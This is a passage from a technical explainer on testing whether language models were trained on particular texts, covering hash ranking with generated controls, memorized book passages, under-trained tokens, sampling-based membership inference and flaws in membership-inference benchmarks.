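Suppose a programming forum tests 100 different hashes from its archive and six rank first. If the model had not been trained on any of them, the chance of six or more ranking first would be about 1 in 7,000. Four would be enough to pass a 1% threshold fixed in advance. The calculation assumes the 100 trials are independent, so a hash that appears on twenty pages counts once.

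As with single tokens, a high rank doesn't show which source a hash came from. The hash of a popular software package may be on thousands of websites, so hashes of files found only in the archive are much better evidence that the archive was in the training data.

This test requires open weights or an interface that scores user-supplied text. Testing 100 identifiers with their controls means scoring 12,800 strings. A top-k list would be of little use, because so many continuations of a random string are about equally likely that the list will usually omit the real one.

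### How bad controls create false positives

The generator has to copy every feature of the real identifiers. In one experiment, Rossi and colleagues flipped the letter case of the controls, so that a lowercase hash was compared with uppercase ones. For identifiers that the model had never seen, this gave a p-value of $10^{-54}$, which looks like strong evidence of training. The correct generator gave a p-value of 0.98.

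A model learns that hashes in file names are nearly always lowercase, so it gives the uppercase controls a low probability. The real hash then always gets a higher probability than the controls, whether or not it was in the training data. Controls of the wrong length did less harm. For unseen identifiers, controls one character too short or too long gave a p-value of 0.34, and controls off by two characters gave 0.054.

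Some formats have hidden rules. In an Ethereum cryptocurrency address, the capitalisation is a checksum that catches typing errors, so a generator that capitalises letters at random produces invalid addresses. A good safeguard is to run the whole procedure on identifiers created after the model's release. If their ranks are not evenly spread, the controls are wrong.

Datasets without hashes may contain other values that can be replaced to make controls. Rossi and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. They replaced 48 with 46, recalculated the answers and used the new problem as a control. After they fine-tuned a small model on 100 of the originals, the test gave a p-value of about 0.000002. But a person chose the number 48, perhaps because it is easy to halve, so the controls don't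 come from exactly the same source as the originals.

### Long passages

For a single piece of prose, the strongest evidence is a high probability for a long, distinctive passage, given only the text just before it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models:

1. Take a stretch of 100 tokens from the book. The first 50 are the prompt, and the last 50 are the passage to score.
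2. Multiply the probabilities of the last 50 tokens, each given all the true text before it.
3. Move 10 characters forward and repeat to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 such windows.
4. Count a passage as memorized if its probability is at least 0.1%, and work out how much of the book such passages cover.

A threshold of 0.1% is high for a 50-token passage, because the passage's probability is the product of 50 token probabilities. If the model gives every token 90%, the passage has a probability of only 0.5%. To reach 0.1%, the tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 87%. Ordinary prose rarely comes close, because a writer usually has several good choices for the next word.

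The results varied widely between books. In Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with at least 50% covered 43%. Starting from the first few words of the first chapter, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got the model to produce nearly the whole book. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, although both books are in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used for training. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3 but had memorized only 0.4% of *Harry Potter*. A low result is therefore not evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

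To check for false positives, they ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above $10^{-15}$, a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates on Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 had memorized four short passages from the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. These appear widely on the web, so a rights holder should discard quotations and standard notices before counting memorized passages.

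Zhang, Das and colleagues explain why such passages are convincing even without perfect controls. If a tester tries a number of prompts, and each could plausibly lead to many different continuations, the chance that an untrained model's likeliest answer is exactly the right one is roughly

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible continuations}}$$

If there are two plausible choices at each step, ten tokens have 1,024 possible continuations, and a tester who tries 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of a lucky match. Fifty tokens have about $10^{15}$ possible continuations, so a lucky match is very unlikely. This calculation falsely assumes that all continuations are equally likely, but it shows why length matters so much. The string "1 2 3 4" has essentially one plausible continuation, so a model that continues it with "5 6 7 8" has not been shown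 to have seen the sequence in training.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with passages from Wikipedia entries dated after that data. For endings of 10 tokens, the model's most likely continuation was exactly right for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary guessing. For endings of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and that text turned out to be in the training data after all.

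Short overlaps with a training corpus are therefore weak evidence. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), texts that are not in a model's training data share runs averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with it, and occasionally runs as long as 49. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) argues that five words is too short a minimum for a claim of memorization, and that adding up many short matches doesn't help if none of them would count alone.

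Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with one measured for each book. They paired a book from Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author, removed quotations from older works from the newer book, and used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

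For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Even the highest corresponds to an average probability of only 38% per token. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. Most of this text is very unlikely to appear in the model's output. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce with 95% certainty, and 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

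The lower thresholds find much more, but the evidence near them is weaker. Each threshold is the highest score in one control book, so it has no certified false positive rate, and another control book might have given a higher value. A rights holder whose passage has a probability of 5% can rely on the older threshold, but at $10^{-18}$ the case depends on how well the control book matches the book being tested.

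The 0.1% test also works with gray-box access to a base model, because a passage can reach a likelihood of 0.1% only if its tokens have high probabilities, so nearly all of them will appear in a top-k list.

### Why names and prose lack perfect controls

The tester has to compare a novel with other unseen texts, because no one draws a novel at random from a list of equally likely novels. Those texts may not be similar enough to the novel for a fair comparison. Articles published after the model's training ended are certain to be unseen, but they mention newer events and people. An author's unpublished drafts are closer in subject, but a finished text is usually more polished, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason.

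Zhang, Das and colleagues use *Harry Potter* to illustrate a further problem with names. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely to be picked. Now suppose a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model will still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the training data still includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about the character. The control would be fair only if someone could replace the name everywhere on the web and train the model again.

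The same applies to the hypothetical Tilda Brackenwell. A tester could put 99 made-up names of the same shape into the same sentence, and the model might give hers a higher probability than any of them, for a p-value of 1%. That would be good evidence that her name was somewhere in the training data, but not that her stories were, since a publisher's catalogue or a review would have the same effect. Real names are also hard to choose as controls, because far more has been written about some people than others.

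Sometimes no closely matched control exists. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester has to use other mysteries or English prose in general as controls. They recommend using the strictest threshold found among the available controls and reporting exactly what the controls were. An imperfect match hardly matters for a long passage that the model gives a probability of 50%, because no plausible control has a probability close to that. But the choice of controls can decide the result when a name scores only slightly better than 99 others.

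## Testing without probabilities, from text output alone

If an interface returns only text, a tester can still estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. An output with probability $p$ appears at least once in $M$ samples with a chance of

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

For a 95% chance of seeing it at all, the tester needs roughly $3/p$ samples:

| Probability of the output | Samples needed |
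|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

One pass through an open-weight model gives all of these probabilities directly, the smallest included.

Seeing an output a few times also gives only a rough estimate of its probability. If it appears three times in 3,000 samples, its probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. For an output with probability $p$, reducing the standard error to a tenth of $p$ takes about $100/p$ samples, or 100,000 when $p$ is 0.1%. If an output never appears in $M$ samples, its probability is below about $3/M$, with 95% confidence.

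These tests assume that the interface samples answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, which requires a temperature of 1 and no cutoff on unlikely tokens. The top_p setting that newer Claude models require removes the least likely tokens, so they never appear, however many samples the tester takes. A model that always reasons first, such as GPT-6 Astra, writes each answer after different hidden text, so counting its answers estimates an average probability over many contexts instead of the probability in the context the tester chose.

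### Repeating a single token

The repetition test loses little without probabilities, because a model repeats a well-trained token almost every time and an under-trained one almost never. If it repeats a token with 95% probability, four requests in a row will all fail only once in 160,000 attempts. A tester can therefore screen cheaply and save the heavy sampling for the failures:

1. Send each candidate once with each of three different prompts. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens this costs about $30 at GPT-6 Sol's prices, the same as with log-probabilities.
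2. Drop every candidate that the model repeats correctly at least once.
3. Send each remaining candidate 299 times with each prompt. If the model never repeats it, its probability is below 1% for all three, which is Land and Bartolo's threshold. This costs about 5 cents per candidate, or $90 for 2,000 of them.
4. Put common tokens of the same script through the same steps.

Text output doesn't show which tokens the model produced, as a top-k list would. A reply that reads "SolidGoldMagikarp" may be the single token or several smaller ones, and only the single token is evidence that the model was trained on it. If the interface allows it, the tester can rule out a reply made of several tokens by limiting the reply to one. A reasoning model would use up that limit on its hidden text, so a correct repetition from such a model is weaker evidence that it was trained on the token.

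### How GPT models handle the spam tokens

Zhang and colleagues ran text-only tests on the gambling and adult phrases that they had found in OpenAI's newer vocabulary. They asked ten GPT models to repeat each token and, separately, to explain it. A repetition counted only if it matched exactly, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the explanations. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats spam tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains spam tokens |
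|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |
| o3-mini | 89.6% | 33.1% | 89.0% | 30.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo serves as a control because its older vocabulary splits these phrases into several ordinary tokens. It repeats every phrase, so the phrases themselves are not hard to repeat. They are somewhat harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo also loses 14 points on the explanation task, so only part of GPT-4o's 44-point drop there comes from the tokens.

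Zhang and colleagues think the spam phrases were common in pre-training, the long first stage on raw text, and then hardly occurred in the later stages. A more obvious explanation is that OpenAI removed the spam before training the models. They prefer their own explanation mainly because a GPT model given one spam token tends to answer with other spam tokens. Spam pages list such phrases one after another, so a model trained on those pages would learn to associate them.

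Their evidence for this is thin, since it comes from the single mC4 news page with spam at its top and bottom. A token's absence from training could also cause this behaviour, because the output vectors of unseen tokens drift together and a model that should output one might well produce another. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, a failed repetition test on a closed chat model doesn't show that the token was rare in the model corpus as a whole. With open weights, a tester could check by running the base model, but OpenAI doesn't offer the base versions of these models.

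### Asking for a translation instead

A model can fail to write a token that it can read. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a single token in OpenAI's vocabulary, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word meaning "people". It had evidently learned something about the token's meaning without learning to produce it. Reading a token depends on its input vector, while writing it depends on its output vector. Asking a model to translate or explain a token tests the input vector without relying on the output vector, so it can detect training that the repetition test misses.

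An experiment from September 2025 used translation to test GPT-5 on the Chinese spam tokens, with help from gpt-oss, a related model whose weights are public. According to *gpt oss*, OpenAI's documentation for its open models, their vocabulary extends the one that GPT-4o and o4-mini use, so anyone can look up a GPT-5 token's input vector in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens have very short vectors, with lengths around 2. They are mostly reserved markers and unusual bytes, which gpt-oss probably never saw in training. At the other end, many gambling and adult phrases have vectors with lengths around 200.

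The experimenter took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked five models, four times each, to translate the token and name its language. Claude 4, which doesn't use OpenAI's vocabulary, answered correctly every time, so the questions were fair. Some of the results, as correct answers out of four:

| Token, roughly translated | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
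| Name of a nationalist military website | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "Official site for chess and card games" | 4 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| "Beijing racing girls" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Watch explicit videos free" | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| "Colour entertainment lottery" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Phoenix Reference" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published results have 49 rows. GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 of them and wrong all four times on 19.

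The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5 trained on those phrases. A model receives a token as a single number, not as characters, so it would have little basis for working out the meaning of a token it had never seen in training. The answers don't show where OpenAI got the phrases. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub, the code-sharing site, tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). GitHub is a plausible source because it hosts spam repositories and lists of banned phrases for content moderation. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, and advertisements for adult sites also appear inside pirated books and films. The experiment shows that GPT-5 trained on phrases that occur on adult websites, but not that it trained on the websites themselves.

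The wrong answers are much weaker evidence. A model that gets a token right half the time would still fail four times in a row in about 6% of cases. The same phrase, an invitation code for a gambling site, appears in two rows of the results, and GPT-5 got it right two or three times in one row and never in the other. Wrong answers also depend on the model's ability. GPT-5 mini was right every time on only four tokens, though nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the other phrases out of GPT-5 mini's training data in particular. No model could translate "colour entertainment lottery", yet its vector in gpt-oss has a length of 208, about a hundred times the length for tokens that probably never occurred in training.

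This wasn't purely a black-box test, because the experimenter used white-box access to gpt-oss to choose the candidates. Readers also objected that the length of an input vector depends not only on how often the token occurred but also on how the developer applied weight decay, whether the input and output layers share their vectors, and perhaps which kind of text came last in training. The objection doesn't undermine the correct translations, since a poor way of choosing candidates would only waste queries. But it does mean that the 18 successes out of 49 don't measure the share of all spam tokens that GPT-5 saw.

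Without a related open model, a tester can compare a model's answers about two spellings of the same name. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, correctly described a library of web icons. Asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts. The difference shows that the model had learned the name but not that token. Besides asking models to repeat tokens, Tang and colleagues ask them to spell tokens and count their characters. Qwen3.8 27B fails at least one of these three tasks on 29,451 vocabulary entries (11.9%). Language models are generally poor at counting characters, so a tester interested in training data should leave that task out.

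### Estimating word probabilities by sampling

Longer strings need a likelihood, and Niu and colleagues estimate one from text alone. The tester may not know how a closed model splits text into tokens, so their method works with whole words:

1. Split the text into words.
2. For each word, send the true text before it and ask for the next word only. Repeat this $M$ times.
3. Estimate the word's probability from the $M$ answers.
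4. Take the logarithm, adding a tiny constant so that a word that never appeared doesn't give minus infinity, and average over all the words.

As with top-k lists, each request has to contain the true preceding text, so the method samples one word at a time. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* does the same.

Step 3 could simply count exact matches, but with ten or even a hundred samples most unusual words would never appear. Niu and colleagues therefore give partial credit to answers with a similar meaning:

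$$\hat p(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(e(x_i), e(\hat x_{ij})) - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the real word, $\hat x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th sampled word, and $e$ turns a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones. The setting $\tau$ controls how much partial credit similar words get.

Suppose the real next word is "mat", and ten samples give "rug" seven times and "roof" three times. If the cosines with "mat" are 0.7 for "rug" and 0.3 for "roof", then with $\tau$ at 0.1 each "rug" counts as 0.05 of a match and each "roof" as 0.001. The estimate is 3.5%, a log-probability of −3.4. Exact counting would give zero, which the added constant (one in a hundred million) turns into −18.4. In a 32-word text, this difference on one word would lower the average log-probability by almost 0.5.

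The smoothing makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate no longer measures the exact word. A model that would always write "rug" gets credit for "mat". This is a serious defect for names, because first names have similar representations, and a model that guesses "Clara" would get some credit for "Tilda". Similarity of meaning doesn't apply to hashes.

### Contrasting prefixes

The second part of the method puts other texts in front of the one under test. Niu and colleagues measure the average log-likelihood three times: with nothing in front ($LL^0$), after seven texts known not to be in the training data ($LL^{nm}$), and after seven known members ($LL^{m}$). The score is

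$$S = \frac{LL^{nm} - LL^{m}}{LL^{0}}$$

The test relies on an earlier observation that putting unseen text in front of a member lowers its likelihood more than it lowers a non-member's. With made-up numbers, a member's log-likelihood might be −2.0 on its own, −2.6 after unseen text and −1.9 after other members. The score is the gap between the last two values divided by the size of the first, which gives 0.35. A non-member might have values of −2.4, −2.5 and −2.3, for a score of 0.08.

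Nearly all the power comes from these prefixes. On 64-word texts with the open model Pythia-6.9B, the sampled likelihood alone has an AUC of 55.4%. Adding the non-member prefix raises it to 77.2%, and adding the member prefix raises it to 86.5%. Without prefixes, the smoothing does slightly worse than exact counting.

The prefixes are also the hardest thing for an outsider to supply, because they require already knowing some members. When Niu and colleagues mislabelled one text in each group of seven, the AUC for 32-word texts fell from 84.8% to 79.8%. With three mislabelled in each group, it fell to 48.7%. Using correctly labelled computer code as the prefix for encyclopedia articles gave only 56.5%. The best substitute was to generate both groups with language models, partly by having the target model complete descriptions of well-known events. This gave 75.3%.

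### How much the missing probabilities cost

The appendix to their paper makes it possible to compare sampling with methods that read the real probabilities. The most relevant one is ReCaLL, a gray-box method that compares a text's likelihood with and without a prefix of unseen text. The figures are AUCs:

| Test texts and model | Samples per word | Plain likelihood, gray-box | ReCaLL, gray-box | Niu and colleagues, text only |
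|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, average of four open models | 100 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| The Pile, Pythia-6.9B | 100 | 74.4% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Newer Wikipedia set, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 73.0% | 96.1% | 89.0% |
| Newer Wikipedia set, Qwen3 8B | 10 | 59.1% | 91.0% | 65.9% |
| Newer Wikipedia set, GPT-5 Chat | 10 | not available | not available | 91.0% |
| Newer Wikipedia set, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | not available | not available | 78.2% |
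| Newer Wikipedia set, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | not available | not available | 66.3% |

With 100 samples per word, the text-only method matches ReCaLL. With ten, it falls 7 points behind on Pythia and 25 points behind on Qwen. The smaller number of samples probably explains much of the gap. On the older Wikipedia texts, the method's AUC for Pythia rises from 68.3% with ten samples per word to 80.9% with 50 and 84.5% with 100. Nobody outside the companies can compute gray-box results, which use the probabilities, for the three commercial models. The text-only results for those models could therefore be close to the gray-box results or, as with Qwen, far below them.

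On texts from The Pile, the prefixes don't help, and plain likelihood does slightly better than either method. Members and non-members in The Pile sets come from the same collection, whereas in the Wikipedia sets the members are about a decade older than the non-members. On Wikipedia, the prefixes may partly be showing the model what old and new articles look like, which is one of several reasons to doubt these benchmarks.

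The commercial results also rest on few texts. Niu and colleagues used 120 members and 120 non-members and set aside seven of each as prefixes. That leaves 113 of each, so a 5% false positive rate means wrongly flagging five non-members. At that rate, the method found 67.3% of members for GPT-5 Chat, 36.5% for Gemini and 22.1% for Claude. With so few texts, chance could move Claude's AUC by about 7 points in either direction.

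For GPT-5 Chat, the smoothing made little difference. The exact-match version of the earlier word-by-word method reached an AUC of 90.6% and found 73.3% of members. Exact counts are better for a rights holder who needs to show that a model has memorized a particular wording, because they are easier to explain and measure whether the model reproduces that wording.

The method makes $M$ requests for each word under each of three conditions, so a text of $L$ words takes $3ML$ requests. Testing 240 commercial texts of about 32 words each, with ten samples per word, took roughly 240,000 requests per model and cost $267 for GPT-5 Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is a little over a dollar per text for GPT-5 Chat, and 100 samples per word would have cost about ten times as much. The 300-token passage that costs about 9 cents to test with a top-k list would take some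 6,750 requests at ten samples per word. If the prefix texts were as long as the passage, this would cost about $21 at GPT-6 Sol's prices, not counting any controls.

### Comparing whole continuations

A much cheaper approach is to give the model the first half of a text and look for pieces of the second half in its replies. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, ask for 50 to 100 continuations and measure how much of the real ending appears in each one as matching runs of words. Suppose only runs of at least three words count. If the real ending has 12 words and a reply contains a run of five of them and a separate run of two, the coverage is 5/12, or 42%. They then combine the scores, for example by taking the highest, since a single close match is strong evidence. For a 300-token passage, 50 continuations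 cost about 9 cents at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

This method gave AUCs of 84% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 91% for GPT-3.5 Instruct on extracts from books, and 83% for GPT-4o on Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024. Hallinan and colleagues also built a harder set that compares old and new versions of the same articles, so that members and non-members cover the same subjects. On this set, the AUC fell to 55% for GPT-4o, and was 57% for GPT-4 and between 58% and 64% for the GPT-3.5 models.

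They conclude that newer models leak less. The evidence is weak because the gaps on the harder set are small and the order reverses on the other Wikipedia set, where the GPT-3.5 models reach only 65% to 68%. On the harder set, coverage reached 64% on the largest LLaMA model, compared with 57% for plain likelihood. Both scores are poor, but reading the probabilities brought no advantage here.

If a model can recite a passage, a tester can sample replies and look for the exact text, without an elaborate score. A 50-token ending with a probability of 50% will almost certainly appear word for word within five replies, and one with a probability of 1% within about 300. Sampling can't detect the weaker memorization that Cooper and colleagues found in books, where probabilities were around $10^{-18}$. A failure to recite is also hard to interpret, because the provider may have trained the model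 to decline such requests or put a filter on its output.

### Multiple-choice quizzes

In a quiz called DE-COP, the tester shows the model four versions of a paragraph, one real and three paraphrased by another language model, and asks which is real. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The tester repeats the question with the versions in all 24 possible orders, because models may favour certain positions.

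Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used this on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, split into 13,962 paragraphs. Parts of each book are free previews and the rest is behind a paywall. For each model, they compared books from before the end of its training data with books from after it, and asked how well the average quiz score separated the two groups:

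| Model | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, public text | Correct answers on unseen books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% | 78% |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, and note that all the books they tested were in LibGen, a collection of pirated books. The split by date is the weak point, since older books may be easier for reasons unrelated to training. They answer that GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff date and shows no such effect. This only partly answers the concern, because a smaller model may be worse both at remembering text and at noticing subtle differences between old and new books. They also report wide confidence intervals for individual books and call the finding preliminary.

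The last column of the table shows that each generation of models is better at picking out the human paragraph in books it can't have seen, just by recognising machine paraphrase. GPT-4o does so 78% of the time. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once this baseline passes 96%, the quiz may no longer detect training on single paragraphs. Better paraphrases would postpone that point. The quiz is also less reliable on material other than books. In tests by Hallinan and colleagues, it matched n-gram coverage on books with GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed close to guessing on Wikipedia articles.

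### What each kind of access can settle

The table compares the three kinds of access on the questions a tester is most likely to ask. The costs are based on GPT-6 Sol's prices and don't include controls.

| Question | White-box | Gray-box, with a top-k list | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token under-trained? | Yes or no for thousands of candidates in one pass | Three requests per candidate; a short list may leave the limit above 1% | Three requests to screen, about 900 to confirm (5 cents); can't compare with a hidden base model |
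| Can the model recite this 50-token ending? | Exact probability, however small | Exact if every token is on its list; 50 requests, about 1 cent | Only if the probability is about 1% or more; 300 replies, about 18 cents |
| Was this ordinary paragraph in the training data? | A weak signal, measured exactly | A weak signal, with only upper limits for rare words | A weak signal plus sampling noise; about $1 for 32 words on GPT-5 Chat |
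| Were these hashes in the training data? | Yes, by ranking groups of them among generated controls | Rarely, since the list usually omits the real continuation | Only if the model recites them |

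## How the inference fails, and how to judge a claim

A claim that a model trained on some text usually rests on a test with a published score, such as an AUC of 85%. A reviewer should first look at the texts used to measure that score. If the texts the model trained on differ in age or style from those it didn't, a test can separate the two groups by that difference alone.

### Old texts against new ones

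Many published success rates come from WikiMIA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia and introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023). Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so the benchmark sorts pages by date. The non-members are 394 event pages created after 1 January 2023, which can't be in the training data of a model finished before then. The members are 394 event pages from before 2017, on the assumption that developers train on Wikipedia. Min-K% Prob, a method introduced in the same paper, reached an average AUC of 72% on extracts from these pages.

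The member and non-member pages are at least six years apart. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well this gap reveals membership, using tests that never query a language model. Their first test classifies a page as a member if its extract contains no date in 2023 or later. It found 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. The best published attack, which uses the model's token probabilities, found 43.2%. Their second test is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. After training on 80% of the labelled pages, it found 94.7% of the members in the remaining 20%.

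They repeated the exercise on eight datasets and beat the best published attack every time. Four of the eight:

| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Best test without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017 | Wikipedia events from 2023 on | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorized | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
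| Scientific papers up to February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The test in the third row labels a paper a member if everything it cites is from before 2022. Vocabulary can differ even between papers from consecutive months. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a command from the template of a conference with a deadline on 8 March.

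The attacks may still detect training data as well as dates. A model finished in 2022 gives low probabilities to names and events from 2023, so newer pages score worse whether or not the older ones were in its data. Duan, Suri and colleagues separated the two effects on the open model Pythia-12B in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using the comparison with a reference model. With Wikipedia non-members from the same period as the members, the AUC was 57.9%. When they replaced those non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, it rose to 79.6%. The model and the source of the members stayed the same, so the increase of about 22 points came from the choice of non-members.

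The problem can affect findings about real companies as well as benchmarks. Shi, Ajith and colleagues chose the Min-K% threshold that best separated 50 books memorized by ChatGPT from 50 books published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 books from Books3 and reported that it flagged more than half of the extracts as GPT-3 training data for nearly 90% of the books. A threshold that only separated older books from newer ones would also have flagged most of these books. GPT-3 may well have been trained on them, but these percentages are weak evidence that it was.

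Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, counted at least ten new attacks published in 2024, most of them tested on datasets assembled after the model's release. They found that a bag-of-words classifier often did better than the attacks on six such datasets. The results for GPT-5 Chat, Gemini and Claude in the previous section come from a newer version of WikiMIA with the same design.

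### What is left on matched texts

Some developers set aside a random part of their data before training. This gives a much fairer comparison, because chance alone decided which texts the model saw. Duan and colleagues used the held-out part of The Pile to test five attacks on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and released the texts and code as a benchmark called MIMIR. Across seven sources, no attack on any model had an AUC above 60%, except on GitHub code, where the best reached 72%.

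They give two explanations. The models were trained on each text only about once in a huge corpus, and the non-members overlapped with the training data. Over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia pages, and 77% of those in the held-out GitHub data, also occur somewhere in the training data.

MIMIR also has a version that keeps only non-members with at most 20% overlap with the training data, which reintroduces the earlier problem. This filter raised the AUC of plain likelihood from 51.6% to 66.6% on Wikipedia and from 67.8% to 87.8% on GitHub, because the remaining non-members are the most unusual ones. Duan and colleagues warn against using it as a benchmark. Niu and colleagues nevertheless used the filtered version for their results on The Pile, where plain likelihood reached 74.4% on Pythia-6.9B. Duan and colleagues' results for the same method and model on the unfiltered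 texts average about 53%.

Even ordinary deduplication can make the groups differ. Suppose a rare document occurs twice. The developer deletes one copy if both fall into the training part but keeps both if they fall into the held-out part, because the developer compares the held-out texts only with the training texts.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this by using Pythia, whose developers removed duplicates from the training data, shuffled it, and published both its order and copies of the model saved during training. The paper uses the copy saved at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Texts that came before that step are members and later texts are non-members, so only the shuffle decided which is which. Four kinds of classifier without access to the model tried to tell the groups apart and had AUCs between 49.0% and 50.5%,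 about what guessing would give, so the groups match.

Six attacks, including Min-K% and ReCaLL, produced 30 AUCs on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All were between 48.7% and 51.3%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so none was significantly better than guessing. The experiment could have missed a true AUC of 52%, but not one of 60%. This way of testing attacks only works for models whose developers publish the training data, its order and intermediate copies of the model.

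Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, published the broadest matched benchmark in October 2026. It covers four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and nine kinds of data from every stage of training. They built it in three steps:

1. Take candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data. Where the developers had kept only texts above a quality score, take those just below the line and compare them with members just above it.
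2. Search the whole training corpus for every 13-token sequence in each candidate, and discard the candidate if the search finds 20% or more of them.
3. Use an optimisation program to choose members with the same lengths, dates and word frequencies as the non-members.

A bag-of-words classifier averaged 50% on the resulting data. The 15 attacks averaged 58%, and the best was the zlib comparison, one of the oldest and simplest, at 68%. Supervised attacks, which learn from labelled examples, did no better, and the best of them fell from 68% to 61% on a kind of data it had not trained on.

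How well the tests work depends mostly on the kind of text. These are average AUCs for the attacks that scored at least 60% overall, a selection that makes them slightly optimistic:

| Kind of text | AUC |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 88% |
| The same kind of problems with worked solutions | 90% |
| Java code | 64% |
| General web pages | 62% |
| Programming questions and answers | 61% |
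| Mathematical web pages | 57% |
| Academic papers | 50% |

Duplication in the corpus doesn't explain the pattern, because the web pages were the most duplicated texts. We therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on mathematics problems holds for a novel or a news article.

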